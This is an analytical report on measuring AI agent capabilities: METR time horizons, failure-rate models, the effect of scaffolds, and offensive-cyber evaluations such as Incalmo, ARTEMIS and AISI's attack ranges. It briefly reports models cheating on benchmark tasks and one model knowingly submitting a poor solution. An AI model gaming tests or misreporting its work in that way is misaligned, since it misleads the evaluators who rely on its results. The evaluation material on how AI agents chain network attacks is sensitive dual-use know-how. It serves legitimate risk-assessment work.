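The last figure comes from a new set of tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. METR had started to run out of long tasks by the spring. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and in May METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cheating then made measurement even harder. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if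 it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, but METR endorsed none of these figures.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's first analysis. For most of the new tasks, the time a human would need is an estimate. The update also included a few tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing a test that METR could use in its research. No model produced a test that METR's staff considered good enough.

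The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human task times could shift the estimate of a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

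The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons after changing all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, as one would expect from a better record.

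Everyday work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which used Epoch's general index instead of direct measurements. Still, a one-week horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean that an agent can do any job that takes a person a week. The scaffold also affects the result.

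### Do agents have a half-life?

METR's curve shows how success falls as tasks get longer, but not why. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple explanation: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a human would need for it. This constant chance of failure, called the hazard rate, gives the formula pⁿ again, with n counting minutes instead of steps. It also gives each agent a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

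The explanation predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32), and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord took the fit to suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

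People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would predict about 6% success at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at correcting their own mistakes. But the human figures also combine workers of different ability, and Ord noted that such a mixture produces the same pattern even if each worker has a constant hazard rate.

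In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption that the risk of failure stays constant during a task. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that describes how the risk changes. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and was 0.37 for people.

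The revision greatly changes the predicted success rate on very long tasks. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant hazard rate succeeds 6% of the time, while one with a falling hazard rate (k = 0.6) succeeds 20% of the time. On a task a quarter as long as the horizon, the agent with the constant rate does better, succeeding 84% of the time compared with 74%. Nobody knows which curve to use at very high reliability. The Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long.

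Nine months later, Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of this kind can show that the risk falls during a task. Ord had noted the same problem for people, with a mixture of workers instead of a mixture of tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of sixteen hours. The risk is constant within every task, but overall success falls by 27% over the first hour of task length and by less than 5% between the eighth hour and the ninth, because almost all successes on long tasks come from easy tasks. Anyone looking only at the overall curve would think that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

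Zhao's proof covers METR's curve and the Weibull curve. For example, a METR curve with a slope β of 0.8 could result whether the risk within each task is falling, constant or rising, given the right mixture of difficulties, so more data of the same type wouldn't show which is true.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's risk of failure changes as it works. If the risk is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task. The chance that both runs succeed should then equal the chance of succeeding once on tasks twice as long, even when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at both lengths. If both runs succeed more often than that, the risk rises during a task, and if less often, it falls.

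Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model. In METR's original data, the results for all five leading models pointed to rising risk. In the newer data, the results for nine of ten leading models did too, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually been timed on. The test also assumes that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. If long tasks are harder per minute, the test would point to rising risk even if the risk stayed constant during each task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give some reason to doubt that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the time a task takes people. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes.

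To settle this, researchers would have to cut the same task off at several lengths and run agents on each version repeatedly. The running-total experiment does something like this for a trivial task, but METR's records don't include such tests for realistic ones.

Many of the long tasks that agents fail probably contain some obstacle that stops the agent every time, and a longer task has more room for one. In repeated runs on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. Across METR's data, according to Nguyen and Fithian's figures as cited by Zhao, an agent's runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If random slips were the main reason that agents fail long tasks, the results would be more mixed.

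How much an attacker gains by trying again depends on why the agent fails. Twenty attempts help a great deal if the agent makes occasional slips, but not at all if it lacks a necessary skill. An agent could also fail every time because it keeps making the same bad decision, which is a failure of integration. Evaluators could distinguish this from a missing skill by testing the agent separately on the step where its runs keep ending.

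## How much the software around a model adds

An agent that fails at the same step in every run might succeed with the same model and better software. In the soft-prompt experiments, for instance, most failures disappeared once the testers passed the first skill's result to the second themselves. A scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, does this kind of work for an agent. If much of an agent's success comes from its scaffold, testing the model in one scaffold may not show what it could do in another.

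### The parts of a scaffold

The table adapts a list of scaffold parts from *Just a Wrapper?* by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026). The last column is a rough guide, because most parts do a little of both.

| Part | What it does | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Let the model search the web, run programs or edit files | Skills and access |
| Context management | Decides what stays in the text the model reads next | Integration |
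| Memory | Stores notes outside that text for later use | Integration |
| Planning prompts | Ask the model for a plan or a to-do list | Integration |
| Sub-agents | Give parts of the job to other copies of the model | Integration |
| Repeated sampling | Collects several attempts and picks one | More reliable skills |
| Self-checks | Have the model review its work and try again | Integration, through recovery |

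Tools are the simplest way to supply a missing skill, such as a calculator for a model that is bad at arithmetic. Some scaffolds do much of the task themselves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, and raised its score by 27.5 percentage points on average. Accuracy was highest where fixed code and rules answered the most questions. Much of the gain therefore came from skill that the strong models had written into the software.

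A model needs context management because it can read only a limited amount of text at once, and its accuracy tends to fall as the text grows. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes two common remedies. Compaction replaces the old text with a summary, and trimming deletes parts of it, such as the output of earlier commands. Both can cause failures, because it is hard to know which details a later step will need. Anthropic therefore keeps a complete log outside the text the model reads, so the agent can reread any part of it.

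The benefit of repeated sampling depends on how well the scaffold chooses among the attempts. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, five independent attempts include at least one correct answer 83% of the time. A scaffold that always recognises the correct answer succeeds 83% of the time, but one that picks at random succeeds 30% of the time. Recognising a correct answer is easy when there is an obvious sign of success, such as a program passing its tests, and much harder when there isn't.

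Each sub-agent starts with a fresh, short text, which keeps the details of one job from cluttering another. The benefit can be small. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, sub-agents improved Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs.

### Gains expressed as training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure these gains. To compare techniques that different researchers had tested on different benchmarks, they converted each improvement into the amount of extra training that would have had the same effect.

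A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise a model's score as much as the technique does. For example, Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

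Most of the techniques had gains above 5. LATS, an agent scaffold, had a gain of more than 10 on programming exercises but cost about 80 times as much to run as simple prompting. Using a second model to choose the best of 100 answers to a mathematics problem gave a gain of more than 26 and cost about 200 times as much.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. Each gain also applies only to the benchmark used to measure it. For example, a calculator may improve a model's arithmetic as much as twenty times the training would, without making it more persuasive.

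When a technique needed extra training, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so people who could never afford to train a leading model could still improve one after its release. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

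Gundlach and colleagues studied more recent agents, using results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of accuracy and cost that includes many models in more than one scaffold. The benchmark and the price of the run accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding which scaffold was used then improved the prediction more than adding which model was used.

In some cases, a scaffold built for a particular benchmark reached the same accuracy as a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues compare this saving to two years of falling AI prices. Changing the scaffold also changed how models ranked. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files, two models had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order when the scaffold changed.

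METR came to a very different conclusion in February 2026. It usually measures time horizons with its own two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Triframe uses copies of the model to generate and rate several actions, then carries out the best one. METR compared these scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI developed for their own models.

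To judge whether the differences could be due to chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the horizons. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of the samples (50.7%). With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant. METR also gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, and its horizon barely changed.

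These results are compatible, mainly because the comparisons used different baselines. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared specialised scaffolds with one general scaffold, in which the model has to write Python code for every action, even a web search. They acknowledge that their results depend heavily on this baseline. Claude Code did exceptionally well with Claude models on one of their benchmarks, but no better than a simple loop on METR's tasks.

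The two studies also measured different things. METR measured only success, so a scaffold that got the same results for a tenth of the price would have shown no gain. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for price before comparing models with scaffolds. Stronger models usually cost more, so this adjustment probably understates how much the models contribute.

The tasks matter too. Programmers normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as it goes, but METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, though no user was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

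Whether scaffolds appear to matter more than models depends on which scaffolds and models a study includes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that scaffolds produced 7.8 times as much variance as models did on software tasks. But the study used three models chosen for their nearly equal scores on a leaderboard, so there was little difference between models to find. *MedicalHarness* (2026) tested five models on medical tasks and attributed 58% of the variance to the model, 12% to the scaffold and 12% to particular pairings of the two. The remaining 18% was variation between repeated runs.

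Most earlier comparisons ignored the variation between repeated runs of the same setup. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured it by running seven models in three scaffolds on software repair tasks and repeating many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, and rerunning the same scaffold changed the same share. On a larger set of tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, was 0.2 percentage points.

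There were exceptions. The OpenCode scaffold was 8 to 9 points worse than the other two with one model, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had reached a length limit. With another model, it was 14 points better than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. A good scaffold for one model can therefore be a poor one for another. The scaffolds' costs differed by less than 10% with some models and by a factor of three or four with another.

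The repeated runs also cast doubt on a popular argument for scaffolds, that each one helps a model solve different problems. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds that used the same older model, GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147, while the five solved 184 between them. But some of the 37 extra problems may come from having five attempts instead of one, because Liu and Han found that the tasks only one scaffold solved in one run were not the ones only it solved in the next.

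### Incalmo

Ordinary agent software may make little difference to a model that can already do the work. Software can add much more when the model has most of the skills it needs but can't combine them. The best example in hacking is Incalmo, which Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) developed at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. The model gives the next step in general terms, and Incalmo turns it into specific actions and tracks the results.

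In the first tests, as summarised by Anthropic, six models tried to attack ten simulated networks, most with 25 to 50 computers. Without the Incalmo software, no model completed a multistage attack on any network. With it, the models fully succeeded on five networks and partly succeeded on four.

Singer and colleagues later tested models on 40 networks and counted a network as a success if the model reached at least one important target in five attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo and on 3 with the best earlier scaffold. Model size mattered less than the software. In a comparison on ten networks, small models with Incalmo succeeded on nine, while larger models with the earlier scaffold succeeded on two.

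Incalmo supplies both integration and skills, and Singer and colleagues partly separated the two by removing parts of it. In one test, they removed the high-level layer but kept the records and a set of ready-made smaller actions. Ten models then failed on all ten networks. The models still had reliable parts, so they had apparently failed at choosing and ordering many small actions. This is good evidence that the software had been supplying integration.

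In another test, Singer and colleagues kept the high-level layer but had Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out the actions itself, with at most ten exchanges for each action. For some types of action, the model could take over that type alone and still succeed on all three networks tested. It failed on all three when it took over every type, roughly as the product rule predicts. So some of Incalmo's success came from more reliable skills.

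The simulated networks had no active defences, and all their weaknesses were publicly known. The developers had also built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind, which became a problem when other researchers tried the system on a real network.

### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 computers, with the university's cooperation, and paid ten security professionals to look for weaknesses in the same network. The researchers built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising agent gives work to sub-agents, keeps notes and a task list, and has each finding checked before it submits a report. ARTEMIS also summarises its progress regularly, which lets it work for many hours.

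The researchers scored each finding by its severity and technical difficulty. ARTEMIS with a mixture of models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its eleven reports were valid.

They also ran GPT-5 in three scaffolds, which makes it easier to see what the software added. The last column gives results on Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking exercises.

| Scaffold with GPT-5 | Score on the real network | Professionals it beat | Exercises solved |
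|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 5 of 10 | 48.6% |
| Codex | 38.6 | 2 of 10 | not tested |
| CyAgent | 19.4 | 0 of 10 | 45.9% |

ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high as CyAgent on the real network, but the two scored nearly the same on the exercises. Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS improves a model's planning and execution in a complicated setting but doesn't add to its knowledge of security. The results fit that explanation well. An evaluator who had used only the exercises would have concluded that the choice of scaffold hardly mattered.

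Some of the difference may come from how long each scaffold worked. ARTEMIS used the full ten hours, while Codex stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent within two hours. Stopping early is partly a failure of integration, but the comparison doesn't show how the other scaffolds would have done if they had continued. The researchers also ran each version of ARTEMIS only once and designed the scoring themselves. The university's security staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

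The models still mattered. ARTEMIS scored 95.2 with the mixture of models. This improvement over its GPT-5 version was bigger than the GPT-5 version's lead over either of the other scaffolds.

Incalmo, also running GPT-5, found nothing. It stalled while exploring the network, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its rigid sequence of tasks. Claude Code found nothing either, because its model refused the task, although the same model did not refuse inside ARTEMIS. A scaffold can therefore affect whether a model refuses a task, as well as what the model is able to do.

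ARTEMIS missed some weaknesses that people found. When the researchers gave it hints about four of these, it found each one at least once. It evidently had the skills to confirm these weaknesses but had not identified where to use those skills.

### Whether newer models need less help

Models have already taken over some of the work that scaffolds used to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early when its context window was nearly full, so Anthropic had its scaffold clear the context and restart. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, so the resets became useless.

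The same trend appears in software repair. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the scaffold. With Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, reached 76.8%, and a much more elaborate scaffold reached 77.6%. Extra features can also lower performance. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a minimal scaffold beat Claude Code and another complex scaffold on research tasks with the same model.

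*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) distinguishes general support, such as a command line, a file system and context management, from procedures written for one kind of task. A strong model may work out the procedures for itself and still depend heavily on the general support, which even a simple scaffold can provide.

In hacking tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended less on special software than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, quotes an Anthropic announcement that Sonnet 4.5 could attack a minority of the simulated networks with only standard tools. According to Anthropic, it succeeded in two of five attempts on a network modelled on a real data breach, where Sonnet 3.5 could succeed only with special software called Incalmo. On five of the nine networks tested, Sonnet 4.5 still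 made no meaningful progress without Incalmo.

Sonnet 4.5 was better than Sonnet 3.5 at both the technical steps of an attack and the decisions between them. With Incalmo handling the details, Sonnet 3.5 had planned a successful attack on the same network, so Anthropic concluded that it could already reason about strategy but lacked technical knowledge. Without Incalmo, Sonnet 3.5 also misunderstood its situation and gave up before finding its targets.

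Not every study finds that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. Before testing five models in three scaffolds for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that the stronger models would depend less on them. But Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, had the largest gap in scores between scaffolds. On the harder tasks, it scored 56% in a simple loop and 84% in a scaffold that split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. These scores exclude attempts affected by a software fault.

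Tools may explain much of that gap. The simple loop used the web differently and had no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had identical tools and helped Opus by similar amounts. Starace had also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might otherwise have done some of the planning. Still, agents in the two structured scaffolds recovered from errors more often. On the harder tasks, 57% and 51% of their attempts that ran into a tool error still ended with the right answer, compared with 38% in the simple loop.

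How much the scaffold adds may depend on whether partial success counts. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on realistic office and software work. Models with higher average scores generally varied less between scaffolds. But when only perfectly completed tasks counted, the scaffold changed the success rate of the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 9 points and that of two other models by 13.5 points. Each combination ran only once, so chance accounts for some of these differences. A small improvement in coordination could plausibly matter more when one missing piece makes the whole task fail, as it would in many attacks.

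More recent models can combine even more of the steps of an attack themselves. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Claude Mythos Preview could find weaknesses, turn them into components of an attack and combine those into a complete attack. Software still limits such a model, for example by setting how long it may work, and the AI Security Institute found that models got further in simulated attacks with larger token budgets. But an attacker whose model can do Incalmo's work itself needs much less expertise and preparation, because security researchers had to write about 8,000 lines of code to build Incalmo.

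## Hacking tests: single challenges and whole attacks

Hacking offers the best evidence on how single skills relate to combined ones, because testers have given the same models both short exercises and complete simulated attacks. Much of this evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' hacking ability since 2023.

### Challenges and cyber ranges

A capture-the-flag challenge is a self-contained hacking exercise in which the goal is to find a hidden string of text, the flag. It tests one or a few skills, such as working out what a compiled program does or breaking weak encryption, and the model knows from the start that there is a weakness to find. AISI has 96 of these "narrow" tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical job and little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require ten years of experience.

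A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent must carry out a whole attack. The agent receives a goal and must decide where to look, which machines matter, and how to use what it learns on one machine to reach another. AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with access to the network, and nobody defends the network.

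### Claude Mythos Preview on both tests

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert challenges. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. The seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps across all its attempts.

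The challenge score can't be used to predict performance on the range, because the challenges aren't the steps of the range. If every step were as hard as an expert challenge, a model that succeeded 73% of the time and couldn't retry failed steps would complete all 32 steps about once in 24,000 attempts. Most of the steps must be much easier than an expert challenge, or the model must recover from many of its failures.

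Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a range built to test skill with industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the industrial equipment, so its failure does not show how much of that skill it has.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is some further evidence of a real improvement, because no model had completed that test before. Reliability per step may have improved only slightly, since by the formula for long chains, a rise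 from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to double the completion rate.

The two kinds of test mostly rank models in the same order. In later results reported by The Decoder, Mythos Preview solved 68.6% of expert tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well, and GPT-5.4 solved 52.4%. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each completed 3 attacks in 10 attempts, and GPT-5.4 completed none. An evaluator who saw only the challenge scores would have ranked the three models correctly, but could not have known that GPT-5.4 would complete no attacks while the other two would complete several.

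### What the token budget changes

A token is a word or a piece of one, and a token budget is the amount of text a model may process and produce in one attempt. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens on its easier challenges, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on the ranges. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. A range score therefore depends on the budget, and a model that stops at step 20 with 100 million tokens might get further with 200 million.

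Extra tokens let a model make second attempts and do the reading and note-taking that keep a long operation on course. Much of the benefit therefore comes from integration. AISI found that recent models gain the most from larger token budgets, which fits the idea that newer models are better at sustaining a long attempt. But an older model might also gain little because it lacks a skill that retrying can't supply.

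The budget also affects AISI's cyber time horizons, which are like METR's but use an 80% success rate and only the narrow tasks. AISI limits the budget to 2.5 million tokens for these estimates because, without the limit, the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

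Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. Its newer version completed The Last Ones, a range that takes experts about 20 hours, in only 6 of 10 attempts, despite having forty times the budget. This drop in success is much steeper than METR's curves would produce, which suggests that completing a range requires something that a long challenge doesn't. But six tasks and one range are very little data, and the human times are rough. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* gives 14 hours for the same range.

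Bowley, a sceptic, thinks Mythos Preview's challenge scores are roughly on the existing trend and its range result is the more important news. AISI's later horizon estimates don't support his claim about the challenge scores, since they come from narrow tasks and also show a jump. Bowley also estimated that a complete attack by the model would cost $2,900 to $3,500, counting failed attempts, compared with $1,750 to $2,625 for a human expert. That estimate was reasonable in April but was soon out of date, because by November a newer model was completing a harder range for a median of $168.

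### Open-weight models as a natural experiment

AISI tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It nearly found two models with equal scores on single challenges but different results on whole attacks. The table shows which closed models the open-weight models resembled.

| Open-weight model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Closest match on The Last Ones |
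|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty but fell one model generation short of it on the range. If narrow skills determined the result, the two models should have got about equally far. DeepSeek V4-Pro dropped further, matching Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but doing worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. The different token budgets probably don't explain these gaps, because the matches on narrow tasks stayed the same when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used the full set of tasks.

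GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI cautions that such a stall may mean either that the model lacks the skill for a particular step or that it can't sustain planning and execution for long enough. Testing the model separately on the step where it stalled would help show which.

There are other possible explanations. Developers may train more heavily on material that resembles public hacking challenges than on anything like a range, which would inflate the narrow scores. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and a poor scaffold could plausibly lower scores more over 100 million tokens than over 2.5 million. AISI treats the range comparison as the weaker evidence because it has few ranges, although results on its other ranges were broadly consistent. The comparison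 is still some of the best evidence that models with similar separate skills can differ in what they achieve with them, but the difference it shows is only a few months of progress.

Price may matter more to an attacker than that difference. A full attempt on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

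### Attacks on three machines in a row

AISI has few ranges because experts build them by hand. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to build 1,148 small ranges from known software weaknesses that other researchers had already packaged one at a time. In each range, the attacker has to take over three machines in order, each giving access to the next.

Weaknesses that work separately rarely work in sequence. When Jiang and colleagues combined them at random, their agent could complete the whole attack on only 4% of the resulting networks, even with tested instructions for every weakness. For instance, the first step might let an attacker read files when the second requires running commands. The figure rose to 43.5% when the researchers matched what each step provides with what the next one requires, and to 60% when they also checked practical conditions, such as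 whether the network's rules would let each step work from its new position.

Jiang and colleagues then tested four models that were told the weaknesses but not how to exploit them. Between 24.5% and 47% of the runs that took the first machine failed to take all three. They call this a "sustained-compromise gap", but it isn't an integration gap, because the chance of completing any chain of uncertain steps falls as the chain gets longer. The last column below shows the product rule's prediction if the second and third machines are as hard to take as the first.

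| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | Product-rule prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 9% |

Every model did better than predicted. Kimi K3 took over the first machine 74% of the time, and after that it took over each later machine about 87% of the time. One likely reason is that runs in which the model refuses the task or can't handle the setup fail at the first machine, so the remaining runs are more likely to succeed. The later weaknesses may also have been easier to exploit. To measure a real integration gap, the researchers would have to test the same models on the second and third machines separately.

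Knowing where to attack made a much larger difference. Kimi K3's success rate on the whole attack was 55.7% when it knew which weaknesses were present and had any passwords it needed, but 20.1% when it had only a map of the network and 15.4% without the map. Adding about 40 irrelevant machines to the network lowered its success rate by only 10.6 percentage points, though it used 70% more commands. These agents were evidently better at using known weaknesses, even three in a row, than at finding out which ones were present. ARTEMIS also had trouble finding weaknesses on the university network.

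### CyScenarioBench

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built a private set of tests around the difference between parts and wholes. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes three levels:

| Level | What the model does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One bounded piece of work, such as writing some code | A single skill |
| Path | Several steps along one branch of an attack | Planning, decisions and use of a long record |
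| Campaign | A full attack with several possible routes and things that go wrong | Whole-task ability, including adaptation and recovery |

The company bases its scenarios on real incidents but builds new networks for them, so that models can't rely on memory. Some scenarios include simulated employees, who vary in how easy they are to deceive. The testers also record how a model fails, for example by choosing the wrong branch, losing track of the situation or making a plan that leads to a dead end.

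Irregular writes that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or fix their own errors. It concludes that tests of single tasks "underestimate operational risk". That doesn't follow, because single-task tests overestimate the risk from a model that can do each task but can't combine them.

Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) lists 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5. A later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 59%.

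### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, have more tests in common than almost any other pair of models. Irregular tested both on CyScenarioBench, on a set of short "atomic" challenges, and on FrontierCyber, where a model must break into real software or hardware with no planted weakness. AISI tested both on Zero Energy, its hardest range. The first five rows of the table come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

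| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | No attempts | All 11 completed runs |

Success on whole scenarios more than doubled while scores on the short tests barely moved, but this could have happened without any improvement in integration. Scores in the 80s and 90s have little room to rise, and small gains multiply over the steps of a scenario. If a scenario had two network steps and four exploitation steps, the gains in the first two rows would by themselves raise success from 27% to almost 59%. This is only an illustration, because nobody outside Irregular knows how many steps of each kind the scenarios have.

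FrontierCyber gives another reason for doubt. Each of its tasks has one objective but is far harder than the atomic tasks, and success on them also more than doubled. The atomic tests had become too easy to show how much the separate skills had improved.

The evasion result is unusual because GPT-6 Astra completed 59% of scenarios but passed only 52% of evasion tests. This would be hard to explain if every scenario required evasion at the level tested, so many probably don't, or the model found ways around it.

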